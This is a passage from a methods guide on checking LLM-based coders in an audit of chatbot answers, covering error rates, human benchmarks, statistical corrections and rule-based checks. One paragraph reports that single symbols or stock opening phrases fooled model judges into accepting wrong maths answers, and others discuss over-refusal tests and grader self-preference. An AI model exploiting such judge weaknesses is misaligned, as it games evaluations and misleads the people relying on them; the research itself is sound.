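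The reply is weaker when an answer has more than one reasonable code, as can happen when coders score even-handedness. Two coders can then disagree without either being mistaken, but the auditor still shouldn't claim much about any single answer when they do.

Low agreement also does less harm to a comparison of engines than to the score of a single answer, as long as the coder makes the same kinds of mistakes with every engine. Two rates describe those mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of answers with a source in which the coder finds it, and specificity is the share of answers without a source that the coder correctly codes "no". Then

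reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

If both rates are the same for two engines, subtracting one reported share from the other gives

reported gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A coder with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70 would report a true gap of 20 points as 10 points. This seriously understates the gap, but with enough answers the coder would still rank the engines correctly.

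### A false gap of 7.5 points

Everything changes when the rates differ between engines. Suppose engines A and B both name a source in half their answers. The coder detects a source 95% of the time for A but only 80% of the time for B, and it wrongly reports one in 10% of the answers that have none. With 200 answers from each engine, the results would be:

| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that name a source | 100 | 100 |
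| Sources the coder finds | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | 10 | 10 |
| Reported total | 105 (52.5%) | 90 (45%) |

The coder reports a gap of 7.5 points between two engines that are equally good at naming sources. Yet it codes 355 of the 400 answers correctly, and its kappa against the truth is about 0.78, which most readers would accept. Kappa is 0.85 for A and 0.70 for B when calculated separately, which hints at a problem. Counting the missed sources identifies the problem, since the coder missed 5 of A's and 20 of B's.

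A second coder might not help. If it had the same error rates as the first, the kappa between them would be about 0.61 if their mistakes were independent and 1.00 if they were identical. Both coders would report the false gap in either case, so the higher agreement would only make the auditor more confident in it.

More questions would have a similar effect. The margin of error for the gap is about 15 points with 90 answers per engine, so a careful auditor would give little weight to a 7.5-point difference. With 2,000 answers per engine, the margin falls to about 3 points, and the same false gap would look statistically significant.

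Hiding which group a message came from doesn't make a coder's error rates equal across groups. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assume it does in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. Their 162 participants read a page that described a chatbot accurately, or as a stronger or weaker model than it was, and then did three tasks with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted the participants' messages into orders and collaboration. It agreed poorly with the majority of three human annotators, with a kappa of 0.27 on 100 messages. The researchers argue that this noise could only shrink the differences between the groups, because the classifier didn't know which description each person had read.

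That conclusion holds only if the errors don't depend on anything else that differs between the groups. When the task was to invent funny acronyms, people who had read an inflated description wrote shorter messages than people who had read an unflattering one. A classifier that tends to mistake long messages for collaboration would have exaggerated the difference, even with no information about which description each person had read. Morabito and colleagues report the classifier's agreement for each task but not for each group, so we can't tell whether this happened. In the audit, differences in the engines' styles could cause the same problem.

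Checking the error rates requires human codes for each engine. Parikh (2026) made such a check in *Conduct Under Pressure*, a study of how 60 models from 13 companies respond to a pushy user, such as one who insists that 5 × 9 is 54 or demands a false doctor's note. Six language models coded whether and how each model held its position, and a code counted if at least three assigned it. Three people, including Parikh, coded 50 of the conversations.

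One finding was that Anthropic's models often name the user's feelings while holding firm. The automated coders assigned this code to all ten Anthropic conversations in the human sample, and two students each assigned it to nine, so the finding doesn't look like a coding error. But Parikh assigned it to only three in a first pass, which shows how much the check depends on who does it. Parikh also concedes that 50 conversations can rule out only a large bias towards one company.

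### Is human consensus the truth?

Studies of automated coding often define accuracy as agreement with people. Hudde and Taflinger (2026) do so openly in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*. They coded 1,419 survey answers from young Americans about dating someone from another political party, and discussed their disagreements until they agreed on one set of codes. The most advanced models matched this set better than two student assistants did.

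"Accurate" here means "coded as Hudde and Taflinger would have coded it". One respondent didn't care about parties as long as the other person had common sense. They coded this as willingness that depends on the situation. A coder who read it as indifference to politics would have been marked wrong, though that reading is reasonable. The definition is still defensible in their study, because they invented the categories and have some authority over what belongs in them. An auditor has less authority over whether an answer about Gaza is fair, since her own view of the war may be the bias she needs to detect.

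Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested human consensus instead of assuming it. Three trained people and five language models coded 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. The codebook had 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning", and a message could receive several. The researchers therefore measured agreement with

Jaccard similarity = codes that both coders assigned ÷ codes that either coder assigned

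If one coder chooses "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and another chooses only "Grading", the similarity is 0.5. The average similarity was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model, so the models had coded badly by the usual standard.

An education researcher who had taken no part in the coding then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. Of the 555 pairs that matched a person against a model, this verifier had a clear preference in 515. The person's codes won 265 times and the model's 250 times (51.5% to 48.5%), a difference that chance easily explains. The models varied a good deal:

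| Model | Share of decisive comparisons won against people |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% |

For some codes, the human coders agreed with each other but the verifier disagreed with them. The human coders had a similarity of 0.48 on "ELA Skills Development", which covers English language arts. When only one of two sets contained this code, the verifier chose that set 61% of the time if a model had added the code, but 30% if a person had. Liu and colleagues think the human coders all interpreted the code too narrowly. The three coders had discussed borderline cases over three rounds beforehand, which would have raised their agreement even if they settled on a poor interpretation.

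Models did worse on codes that depend on an unstated teaching purpose. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adapting support to students at different levels, the verifier preferred the set with the code 86% of the time when a person had added it and 27% when a model had.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The verifier chose between whole sets of codes, so a code could win or lose because of the codes next to it, and half of the codes had 18 or fewer comparisons. The three most successful models also assigned more codes per message than people did (1.64 to 2.10 on average, compared with 1.52), so a verifier who liked fuller sets would have favoured them. GPT-4o, which left 41% of the messages uncoded, did poorly. The study also used only one verifier, and another expert might have sided with the human coders. It is good evidence that agreement and expert judgement can lead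 to different conclusions, but weaker evidence about who was right on a particular code.

Adjudication, in which someone settles the coders' disagreements, can make a human standard look more reliable than it is. In Parikh's study, Krippendorff's alpha for the manner codes was 0.46 among the three human coders and 0.66 among the six automated coders. Parikh then reviewed the codes on which people and models differed, accepting 113 and rejecting 73. Alpha for the human coders' revised codes rose to 0.79, and Parikh's revised codes matched the models' majority with a kappa of 0.83.

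One person made all the rulings, so the 0.79 mostly reflects that person's consistency. At least three of the six models had proposed 112 of the 113 accepted codes before Parikh accepted them. The models were therefore agreeing with a standard they had helped write, and Parikh calls the 0.83 partly circular.

Some independent evidence suggests that the revisions were improvements. Parikh revised the first of the three sets, which was Parikh's own, before one of the students had coded anything, and this student never saw the models' codes. The revision raised the kappa between Parikh and the student from 0.33 to 0.83 on naming feelings and from 0.26 to 0.80 on warning the user. The models had apparently noticed things that Parikh had overlooked. The revision added most to these two codes, though, so they are weak evidence about the other 15.

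The auditor should keep the original human codes and publish the agreement from before and after any discussion.

### The test against a second person

A gentler standard is to ask whether an automated coder agrees with one person as well as a second person does. *sudo L7*, a benchmark that tests coding agents on realistic software tasks, is a recent example. Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, had engineers judge whether agents' work met written criteria. On five tasks, a second engineer repeated the judgements without seeing those of the first. The researchers then compared the second engineer and three models with the first engineer:

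| | Second engineer | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on a criterion (293 verdicts) | 85% | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Same choice of the better attempt (15 pairs) | 14 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

On single criteria, the models seem as good as another engineer. But the engineers weren't fully blinded. Whenever all three models agreed, both engineers saw that verdict before they confirmed or overturned it. This could have made the engineers agree more with the models and with each other, so all the figures in the first row may be too high.

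A model can also agree with a person on individual criteria but disagree on the overall judgement. GPT-6 Astra had one of the highest rates of agreement on criteria, but it chose the same attempt as the first engineer in only 9 of 15 pairs, which isn't far from guessing. Fifteen pairs is a very small sample, and Heiner and colleagues give a confidence interval of 32% to 84%. The reported comparison didn't include GPT-6 Sol, the model that grades the benchmark.

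The comparison also has to be like for like. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, GPT-5 scored the quality of participants' submissions. Three human raters also scored 54 submissions per task, without knowing the model, the description or GPT-5's scores. The average correlation was 0.301 between GPT-5 and the raters, and 0.298 between one rater and another. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

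However, they compared GPT-5 with the average of the three people, and the people with each other one at a time. An average is less noisy than a single person's scores, so it is easier to agree with. If the raters are equally reliable and correlate with each other at r, then a fourth such person should correlate with the average of the three at about

r × √(3 ÷ (1 + 2r))

The last column applies this formula to each task:

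| Task | Two people | GPT-5 and the average of three people | Estimate for a fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a picture | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Writing to an employer | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 |
| Inventing funny acronyms | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 |

On the picture task, which has a visible target, GPT-5 did slightly better than another person probably would. On the writing tasks, it did about half as well. All these correlations are low, and the people's disagreement about what is funny or persuasive limits how much anyone could learn from a single submission's score.

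GPT-5 also agreed more closely with the human scorers on work produced with Claude models (0.483) than with GPT models (0.179). It scored the GPT submissions 0.33 points higher than the human scorers did and the Claude submissions 0.15 points higher, which is consistent with self-preference. The sample is too small to rule out chance for either difference.

#### Would the conclusions change?

Baranski and colleagues propose a standard with two requirements. Automated codes should differ from human codes no more than two independent sets of human codes differ from each other. The study's conclusions should also be the same whether people or models did the coding.

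To test this, they hired research assistants to recode the messages from the three experiments and compared the new codes with both the original human codes and the models' codes. Average kappa was 0.750 between the models and the new assistants, and 0.682 between the new assistants and the original coders. The main findings also held. In one experiment, for instance, players reached the efficient outcome more often after a message that contained a promise, regardless of which people or models had identified the promises.

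The comparison slightly favored the models over the original coders. The new assistants and the models worked from the same materials and in equal numbers, while the original studies had used other methods and different numbers of coders. Some of the disagreement behind the 0.682 may therefore come from the change of method. Two sets of human codes made with the same instructions would have been a harder standard for the models to match.

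The second requirement is more useful to the auditor because she needs agreement on individual codes only to get the comparison right. She could have two separate teams of people code a sample, then check whether both teams' codes and the models' codes rank the engines in the same order. But if the people and the models all miss engine B's sources, their conclusions will match and the codes will meet both requirements despite the false gap.

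Baranski and colleagues also explain why a model might agree closely with people and still be less accurate than they are. They treat human codes as an imperfect signal of the truth and the model's codes as an imperfect copy of the human ones. Suppose people get 90% of yes-or-no codes right, the model reproduces their codes 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. The model is then right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). This account may underestimate current models, since the verifier in Liu and colleagues' study preferred some models' codes to those of trained people.

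#### Leaving one person out

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a formal procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human coders, using a modest sample of human codes. The auditor needs at least three human coders. She leaves one out and checks, for each answer, whether the automated coder or that person agrees better with the others, then repeats this for every person. The automated coder does well if it can stand in for most of them, after a small allowance in its favour and a correction for running several tests.

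Parikh ran the test twice. Against the human coders' original codes, four of the six automated coders passed, and each beat all three people. None of the six passed by itself against the revised codes. The automated codes were the same in both runs, but the people's agreement had risen from 0.46 to 0.79, so each person had become a much better substitute for the other two.

The test is therefore easiest to pass when the people are inconsistent. An auditor who recruited three careless people could get her coder to pass, but she would learn only that the coder is no worse than they are.

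### Correcting the scores with a human sample

The auditor can measure her automated coder's errors on a random sample of each engine's answers and correct for them. People code the sample without seeing the engine's name or the automated codes. With only 360 answers, they might as well code everything, so suppose she has expanded the audit to 2,000 answers per engine.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It solves the earlier equation for the true share:

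corrected share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Applied separately to each engine in the example, it gives

engine A: (0.525 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.425 ÷ 0.85 = 0.50

engine B: (0.45 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.35 ÷ 0.70 = 0.50

The false gap disappears when each engine's share is corrected with its own sensitivity. If the auditor saved work by using the average sensitivity of 0.875 for both engines, the corrected shares would be 54.8% and 45.2%, and the false gap would grow from 7.5 points to 9.7.

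Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines this shortcut. The formula divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for one whose codes are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a low J turns a small mismatch between engines into a large error. In one simulation, J was 0.3 for one model's answers and 0.6 for the other's, and the scores with the shared correction were further from the truth than the uncorrected scores.

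Fiedler also tested the shortcut on exam questions. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. In that subject, a shared correction could put the wrong model ahead with apparent confidence. He advises researchers to report J for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing a correction is safe, because a real difference can go undetected in a small sample.

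Even when applied separately to each engine, the formula works only if the human codes are correct and the error rates in the sample hold for the rest of that engine's answers. If the sample contains only answers about Sudan and the coder misses more sources in answers about Gaza, the correction will be wrong. But the sample doesn't need the same share of "yes" answers as the full set. If few answers lack a source, the auditor can include more of them to estimate specificity more precisely, as long as they are typical of the answers without a source.

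#### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human codes and uses the automated ones to make the estimate more precise. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. In a refined version that Fiedler tested,

estimate = people's average in the sample + λ × (coder's average on all answers − coder's average in the sample)

Suppose λ is 1. The coder reports a source in 45% of all engine B's answers. In the sample, people find a source in 53% of answers and the coder in 47%. The estimate is 53 + (45 − 47), or 51%. The sample happened to contain slightly too many answers with sources, and the coder's results on the full set correct for that.

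The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the coder's codes are useless, λ will be close to 0 and the estimate will depend almost entirely on the human codes. The same formula works for scores. If the coder gives engine C an average of 3.4 for even-handedness and people score the sampled answers 0.3 points higher than the coder does, the estimate with a λ of 1 is 3.7.

This method makes no assumption about why the coder errs. The sample must represent all of that engine's answers, which a random draw ensures. If the auditor adds extra answers without sources, the basic formula is biased unless she gives those answers less weight. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula partly because it is less sensitive to this kind of difference between the sample and the full set.

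#### How many answers people need to code

The corrected figures need wider confidence intervals than the raw ones, because the auditor has only estimated the coder's errors. For the older formula, the variance of one engine's corrected share is approximately

[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

where p is the reported share, θ the corrected share, q₁ the sensitivity, q₀ the specificity and n the number of answers that the automated coder scored. In the human sample, m₁ answers name a source and m₀ do not. More automated codes shrink only the first term. The other two depend on how many answers people code, so cheap automated coding can't remove them.

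In the example, with 2,000 automated codes per engine, the 95% margins of error for the gap between A and B would be roughly:

| Human-coded answers per engine | Human codes alone | Sensitivity and specificity formula | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.9 points | ±12.3 points | ±9.0 points |
| 200 | ±9.8 points | ±9.1 points | ±6.5 points |
| 400 | ±6.9 points | ±7.1 points | ±4.9 points |

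(These figures treat all answers as independent. A real audit should resample whole questions, as it would for an agreement coefficient.)

Quadrupling the number of human codes roughly halves the margin. The older formula does little better than using the human codes alone, and slightly worse at 400 answers. It uses the human sample only to estimate the automated coder's error rates, not to measure directly how often the engine names a source. Prediction-powered inference uses the sample for both, and with 400 human codes per engine it is about as precise as 800 human codes without an automated coder.

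The number of human codes needed depends heavily on the case. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the coder has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and about 200 human codes are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But that coder reports a share of 30%, which is what false alarms alone would produce, so the corrected share is 0. The interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below 0. If the same coder reported 50%, the interval from 200 human codes would be about 21 points wide.

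Both methods correct the automated coder towards the human codes, so they can't remove a mistake that the human coders also make. Suppose the blinded human coders also overlook one in ten of engine B's sources because B works them into its sentences. The corrected share for B will then be about 45% instead of 50%, and coding a larger sample will only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

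## Checking judgement-like scores with fixed rules

Human codes take time to collect. A rule-based scorer, a fixed program that always gives the same score to the same text, is a quicker check on the automated coder. It doesn't account for meaning, so its mistakes are crude, but they are easy to trace and often differ from a language model's.

The auditor could use six kinds of rule:

| Rule | Use in the audit | Typical mistake |
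|---|---|---|
| Pattern match | Finds "according to" followed by a name | Misses "Reuters counted 60 dead" |
| Word list | Counts words such as "massacre" or "reportedly" | Counts a loaded word that the answer only quotes |
| Number parser | Turns "1,200" and "1.2 thousand" into 1200 | Takes a year for a death toll |
| Date parser | Puts "3 March" and "March 3rd" into one form | Reads 04/03 as 4 March when it means 3 April |
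| Citation counter | Counts the citations in an answer | Counts one outlet five times |
| Format check | Tests whether an answer is under 300 words or contains a list | Misses a list written as a sentence |

Some of these tasks are so mechanical that a program does them better than a language model. In Pombal and colleagues' instruction-following test, a program can check every criterion, but the 12 models' verdicts were correct on only 81% to 91% of them.

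### What repeatability gives

A fixed rule gives the same text the same score every time. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo code the same tweets in eight African languages on two consecutive days. Agreement between the two days was very good, with weighted kappas of 0.93 to 0.99, though a word list would have had a kappa of exactly 1.

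A model update halfway through an audit can change how answers are scored. For example, GPT-4 was more likely than GPT-3.5 Turbo to code neutral tweets as positive or negative. A fixed rule can't change like this as long as the auditor saves the program and the versions of any software it depends on.

The engine's name also doesn't affect a rule's score, unless that name is on one of the rule's lists. But the rule can still favour the engine whose style fits its patterns. Running it again won't reveal this bias, because the result will be the same.

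### A rule for death tolls and sources

The auditor could write a rule that finds a death toll and its source in four steps.

1. It looks for a number followed, within three words, by "killed", "dead" or "deaths".
2. If "between", another number and "and" come directly before that number, it records the two numbers as the lowest and highest toll. Otherwise it records a single toll.
3. It removes the commas from the numbers.
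4. It looks for "according to" and records the words that follow, up to the next comma or full stop. It also accepts "(source: Reuters)", the form into which she has put all the citations.

Suppose an answer contains the words "between 1,100 and 1,200 people were killed, according to the health ministry". "Killed" is the third word after 1,200, so the rule accepts that number. It then finds "between 1,100 and" in front of it and records a lowest toll of 1100 and a highest of 1200. The source is "the health ministry". (The rule has to treat a comma between digits as part of the number. A pattern that accepts only unbroken digits would find "200 people were killed".)

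Another answer might say, "The health ministry put the number of dead at eleven to twelve hundred." This gives the same information, but the rule records no toll and no source because the sentence has no digits, puts the number after "dead", and doesn't contain "according to".

She could add number words, let the number follow the death word, and accept "put" as a sign of a source, but each addition would produce false positives. If numbers can follow the death word, "killed in 2023" would be counted as 2,023 deaths. If "put" indicates a source, "the army put up roadblocks" would be counted as citing one. Even the original rule would find 2,023 deaths in "In 2023 gunmen killed a judge".

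If engine A usually writes like the first answer and engine B like the second, the rule will wrongly score B as rarely giving tolls or naming sources. She should therefore write the rule using practice answers from all four engines, test it on new ones, and publish its sensitivity and specificity for each engine, as she would for any other coder.

### When the coder finds 12 points and the rule finds 3

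Suppose the automated coder and the rule both check 100 answers from each of two engines for a named source:

| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Both find a source | 56 | 53 |
| Only the coder finds one | 16 | 7 |
| Only the rule finds one | 2 | 2 |
| Neither finds one | 26 | 38 |
| Coder's total | 72 | 60 |
| Rule's total | 58 | 55 |

The gap between A and B is 12 points when measured by the coder and 3 when measured by the rule. We can't tell from the totals whether the coder is biased in A's favour, the rule misses more of A's sources than B's, or both.

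All 9 points of the difference come from the 27 answers on which the two scorers disagree, so people should code those by hand, without knowing which engine wrote an answer or which scorer found a source in it. The auditor should also mix in answers on which the scorers agreed, because people may read the answers differently if they know that all of them are disputed.

If most of A's 16 coder-only answers name no source, the coder has marked too many of A's answers, perhaps by counting phrases like "reports indicate". If most of them do name one, the rule has missed those sources. Suppose people find a source in 15 of A's 16 coder-only answers, in 6 of B's 7, and in none of the four answers that only the rule marked. A then has 71 answers with a source and B has 59, so the gap is still 12 points and the coder seems to be right.

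The gap between A and B may be smaller than the scores suggest. Suppose the auditor also has people read half the answers in which neither scorer found a source, 13 from A and 19 from B. They find that none of A's answers name a source but five of B's do, all in sentences like "Reuters counted 60 dead". This suggests that both scorers missed a source in about 10 of B's 38 unsourced answers. Counting those raises B's total to about 69 and reduces the gap to 2 points.

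She could not have found this by checking the disagreements, because both scorers made the same mistake. Five out of 19 is a rough estimate, so she should have people read the other 19 as well. She also needs a sample of the answers in which both scorers found a source, since both might count "according to some reports" as one.

Even a small error rate among verdicts that agree can matter a lot when there are many of them. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) had the language model LongCat-2.0 check 4.23 million answers in a public training set five times for noncompliance, meaning that the answer didn't deliver what the user had asked for. The model judged 94.75% of the answers compliant in all five passes, but a person who read 150 of those without seeing its verdicts judged 4 to be noncompliant.

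At a rate of four errors in 150, the full set would contain about 107,000 missed cases, roughly twice the 54,004 answers that the model marked as noncompliant all five times. The true number could be from about 40,000 to 270,000, and Glass and Miron consider four cases too few to draw conclusions from. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checked 2,000 answers from this group and marked them all as compliant, and the errors were found only when people read the agreements.

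### Detecting refusals

Researchers can detect refusals by searching for set phrases, using a classifier trained on examples, or asking a language model. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing chatbots for safety, describes all three and warns that a ready-made classifier may miss the way a particular application refuses.

Phrase matching can work well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods of labelling answers to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Three of the researchers also labelled every answer. Phrase matching agreed with their consensus on 90.0% of the answers (kappa 0.80), and WildGuard, a language model trained for content moderation, agreed on 96.3% (kappa 0.93). Pairs of researchers agreed on 89.7% to 95.3%.

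The results were very different on Glass and Miron's training set. People had labelled 450 of its answers, 241 of them as noncompliant. Two published phrase lists found 4.1% and 5.4% of the noncompliant answers. Three trained classifiers found between 0.4% and 17.0%, and WildGuard found 94.1%.

Most of the contrast probably comes from how the target was defined. Prompts that sound dangerous tend to produce stock apologies, which phrase lists can recognize. Many of the noncompliant answers in the training set state that a passage doesn't contain the requested information, and the lists weren't designed to find those. The lists also flagged ordinary answers. When Glass and Miron ran the better-known list on the whole set, 81% of the answers it flagged were ones LongCat had scored as compliant all five times.

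WildGuard flagged seven times as many answers as LongCat did in all five passes, and only 19.5% of WildGuard's flags were correct by LongCat's labels. Its real precision is probably higher, since those labels miss some noncompliance.

Phrase lists used to detect refusals can flag answers that are not refusals. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort", which a filter looking for "sorry" counts as a refusal. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I don't", so it would flag an answer that begins "I don't think either army has published a count" and goes on to give an independent estimate. In that study, people review the answers after the phrase search. The study avoids relying on a model instead, because the model might refuse to judge an answer that sounds harmful.

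A word list does better when the researcher writes it for a narrow task. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) used terms such as "undefined" and "no solution" to detect when models declined unanswerable questions, many of them about maths or code. A model-assisted review of 4,500 outputs found only four false alarms, but it had no separate category for refusals that the list missed. The researchers later replaced the list with a model-assisted rubric.

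A language model judge can mistake a hedged answer for one that doesn't commit itself. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a detector that combined keywords with a model judge looked for noncommittal answers. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 84 of 100 answers, and 13 of its 16 errors were false alarms. Most of the false alarms happened because the judge gave too much weight to hedging. Some of the flagged answers argued at length that there wasn't enough information but then gave a definite answer.

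That mistake would count against an engine that adds three caveats before giving a death toll. The auditor's number rule would still find the toll. A phrase list would miss a blank answer like "Reliable figures for this strike aren't available", so she should count an answer as blank when it gives no number and use the phrase list only for stock refusals.

### Checking answers in mathematics

Fixed rules should work well for checking mathematics, since each question has a known answer. Researchers use rule-based checkers to train models, rewarding answers that match the correct one.

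Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, built a test set of 8,000 answers to problems from four maths datasets. GPT-4o labelled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the answer key, and its labels closely matched those of two human annotators (kappa 0.93). On answers from a strong reasoning model, three common rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or higher, so almost every answer they accepted was correct. But the simplest checker had an average recall of only 86%, so it rejected about one correct answer in seven.

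One question asked for an angle, and the answer key had π/4. The model answered 45°, which is the same angle, but the rule rejected it. A language model with only 1.5 billion parameters converted the units and accepted the answer.

The rules' recall also fell as the answering models got stronger, because strong models solve harder problems, whose answers can take more complicated forms. The program therefore missed a larger share of the stronger models' correct answers. This is differential error, even though the program has no information about the models.

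Language models can be worse in the other direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule and a language model on 500 answers to maths problems:

| | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 52 | 0 |
| Language model | 81 | 168 |

The rule made far fewer mistakes than the language model, and they were all of one kind. For example, it rejected 0.028672 because the answer key gave the same number as a fraction, 448/15625. The language model accepted a garbled attempt at adding up a series.

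*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, concludes that model-based checkers lean towards accepting answers. They can also be easy to fool. In one experiment it describes, single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the share of wrong answers accepted to 80.6% for Llama 3 70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. Those models are old now, and not all checkers lean this way. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

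Rules do much worse when answers can take many forms. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers from several fields that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of them, and a model-based checker accepted 78.7%. The rule-based checker did worst when the answer was a list or text. These figures measure agreement with Gemini, not accuracy, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored 100%. Still, Gemini's mistakes alone can't explain such a large gap. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem on science questions, where the three rules accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

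A rule-based checker gives the same verdict on an answer every time, but checkers written by different people can disagree. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) ran several of them on the same answers. In one case the correct answer was a list of ten whole numbers, and the model had put them in two separate boxes instead of one. One of the three checkers accepted this answer, as did OpenAI's o3, but the other two checkers rejected it.

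Huang and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the rule to check every answer and a small language model to reconsider only those the rule had rejected. This raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. The auditor could code her answers this way, but the rule would then be part of her coder and no longer a separate check on it.

### Word lists and tone

The evidence favours language models much more clearly for tone and emotion. Rathje and colleagues compared word lists and GPT with human ratings of 213 news headlines. The word-list method counted emotional words and reversed any within three words of a negation, so "not happy" counted as negative. Its scores for sentiment and four emotions correlated with the human ratings at 0.22 to 0.30, compared with 0.56 to 0.77 for three versions of GPT.

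*The Assessment of Body Image Based on Large Language Model* found a smaller advantage for language models on 200 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. A word list's correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.18 to 0.34, and the best model's ranged from 0.39 to 0.65. The paper reports that all the models did significantly better than the list, but 200 posts are far too few to establish this for positive attitudes, where Llama's correlation was 0.351 and the list's was 0.342.

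Hand-written patterns have also coded some categories of text more accurately than GPT did, according to earlier work mentioned in *Qualitative Coding with GPT-4* (Liu, Zambrano and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own tests suggest that GPT-4 does poorly on the same codes that people find hard to agree on. An auditor whose code is vague would therefore gain little from choosing a better scorer.

Abdou, Sahi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs*, used two methods to measure how far clients of an online therapy service distanced themselves from their problems. A fixed rule averaged the share of verbs not in the present tense and the share of pronouns other than "I", "me" and "my". Llama 3.1 70B also rated each message for distance. The correlation between the two measures was 0.51.

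The researchers then read messages on which the measures differed most. In one, which they paraphrased for privacy, a client wrote "My lawyer and accountant are puzzled by this situation". The tone is detached, but the rule gave it the lowest possible score because of "my" and the present tense. Another client described a happy weekend in which "we slept in, went to yoga, and played cards". This message got the highest possible score because of "we" and the past tense, although nothing about it suggests distance. The model's ratings were more sensible in both cases.

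This is good evidence of how the rule fails, but it isn't a fair comparison of the rule and the model. The researchers were looking for reasons why the model did better, and they read only cases where the two disagreed. They also had to leave out every message without a verb or a pronoun, since the rule couldn't score those. The clients' own questionnaires about depression and anxiety provide better evidence for the model. The rule's scores and the model's ratings were both related to the symptoms, but in comparisons between clients the relationship was significantly stronger for the model's ratings.

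Most of the models in these studies are from 2024 or earlier, and word lists haven't improved since. So when a list and a current model disagree about the tone of an answer, the list is probably wrong. The list is still useful for finding engines on which the two disagree unusually often.

### Predicting the relation in advance

A fixed rule can check the parts of a judgement that depend on predictable wording. It can count hedges such as "reportedly" and "unconfirmed", but it can't assess whether a claim needs one. It can find most named sources and stock refusals if the auditor has tested it on answers in every engine's style.

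Rules can find only partial signs of even-handedness. A rule could check whether the answer mentions both armies, count the loaded words near each army's name, or compare how often the answer uses "said" and "claimed" for each army. An answer that always writes "the army said" and "the RSF claimed" probably isn't even-handed. But an answer can pass all these tests and still be badly wrong, like Grok 4's summary of the Srebrenica genocide.

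The auditor should write down how she expects each rule's result to relate to the coder's score before she compares them. Otherwise she could explain any result in the coder's favour, taking a high correlation as evidence that the coder is accurate and a low one as evidence that it detects things the rule can't.

Her predictions might look like this:

| Code | Rule | Expected relation | Warning sign |
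|---|---|---|---|
| Names a source | Looks for "according to" or "(source: …)" | Same code on at least 80% of each engine's answers; most disagreements are sources only the coder finds | Such disagreements are much more common for one engine |
| Death toll | Number parser | Same figure in at least 90% of the answers where both find one | One engine's figures often differ by a factor of 10 or 1,000 |
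| Even-handedness | Difference in loaded words between the two sides | Correlation between −0.2 and −0.6 for each engine | No correlation, or a positive one, for one engine |

The cut-offs are examples, and the auditor should set her own using the practice answers. The even-handedness correlation should be negative, because answers with more loaded words for one side should score lower. It shouldn't be close to −1, because then the coder would be doing little more than counting words, and she could replace the coder with the word list. For death tolls, she can also calculate limits of agreement between the rule and the coder, as she would for two coders.

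She can use a warning sign to decide where to send human readers. It isn't a reason to adopt the rule's scores, since the rule itself may be failing for that engine.

### Exchanging two names

The auditor can test both scorers without any human codes by changing a text in a way that shouldn't affect its score. This is called an invariance test. For example, she can swap two names in an answer and check that each scorer gives both versions the same score.

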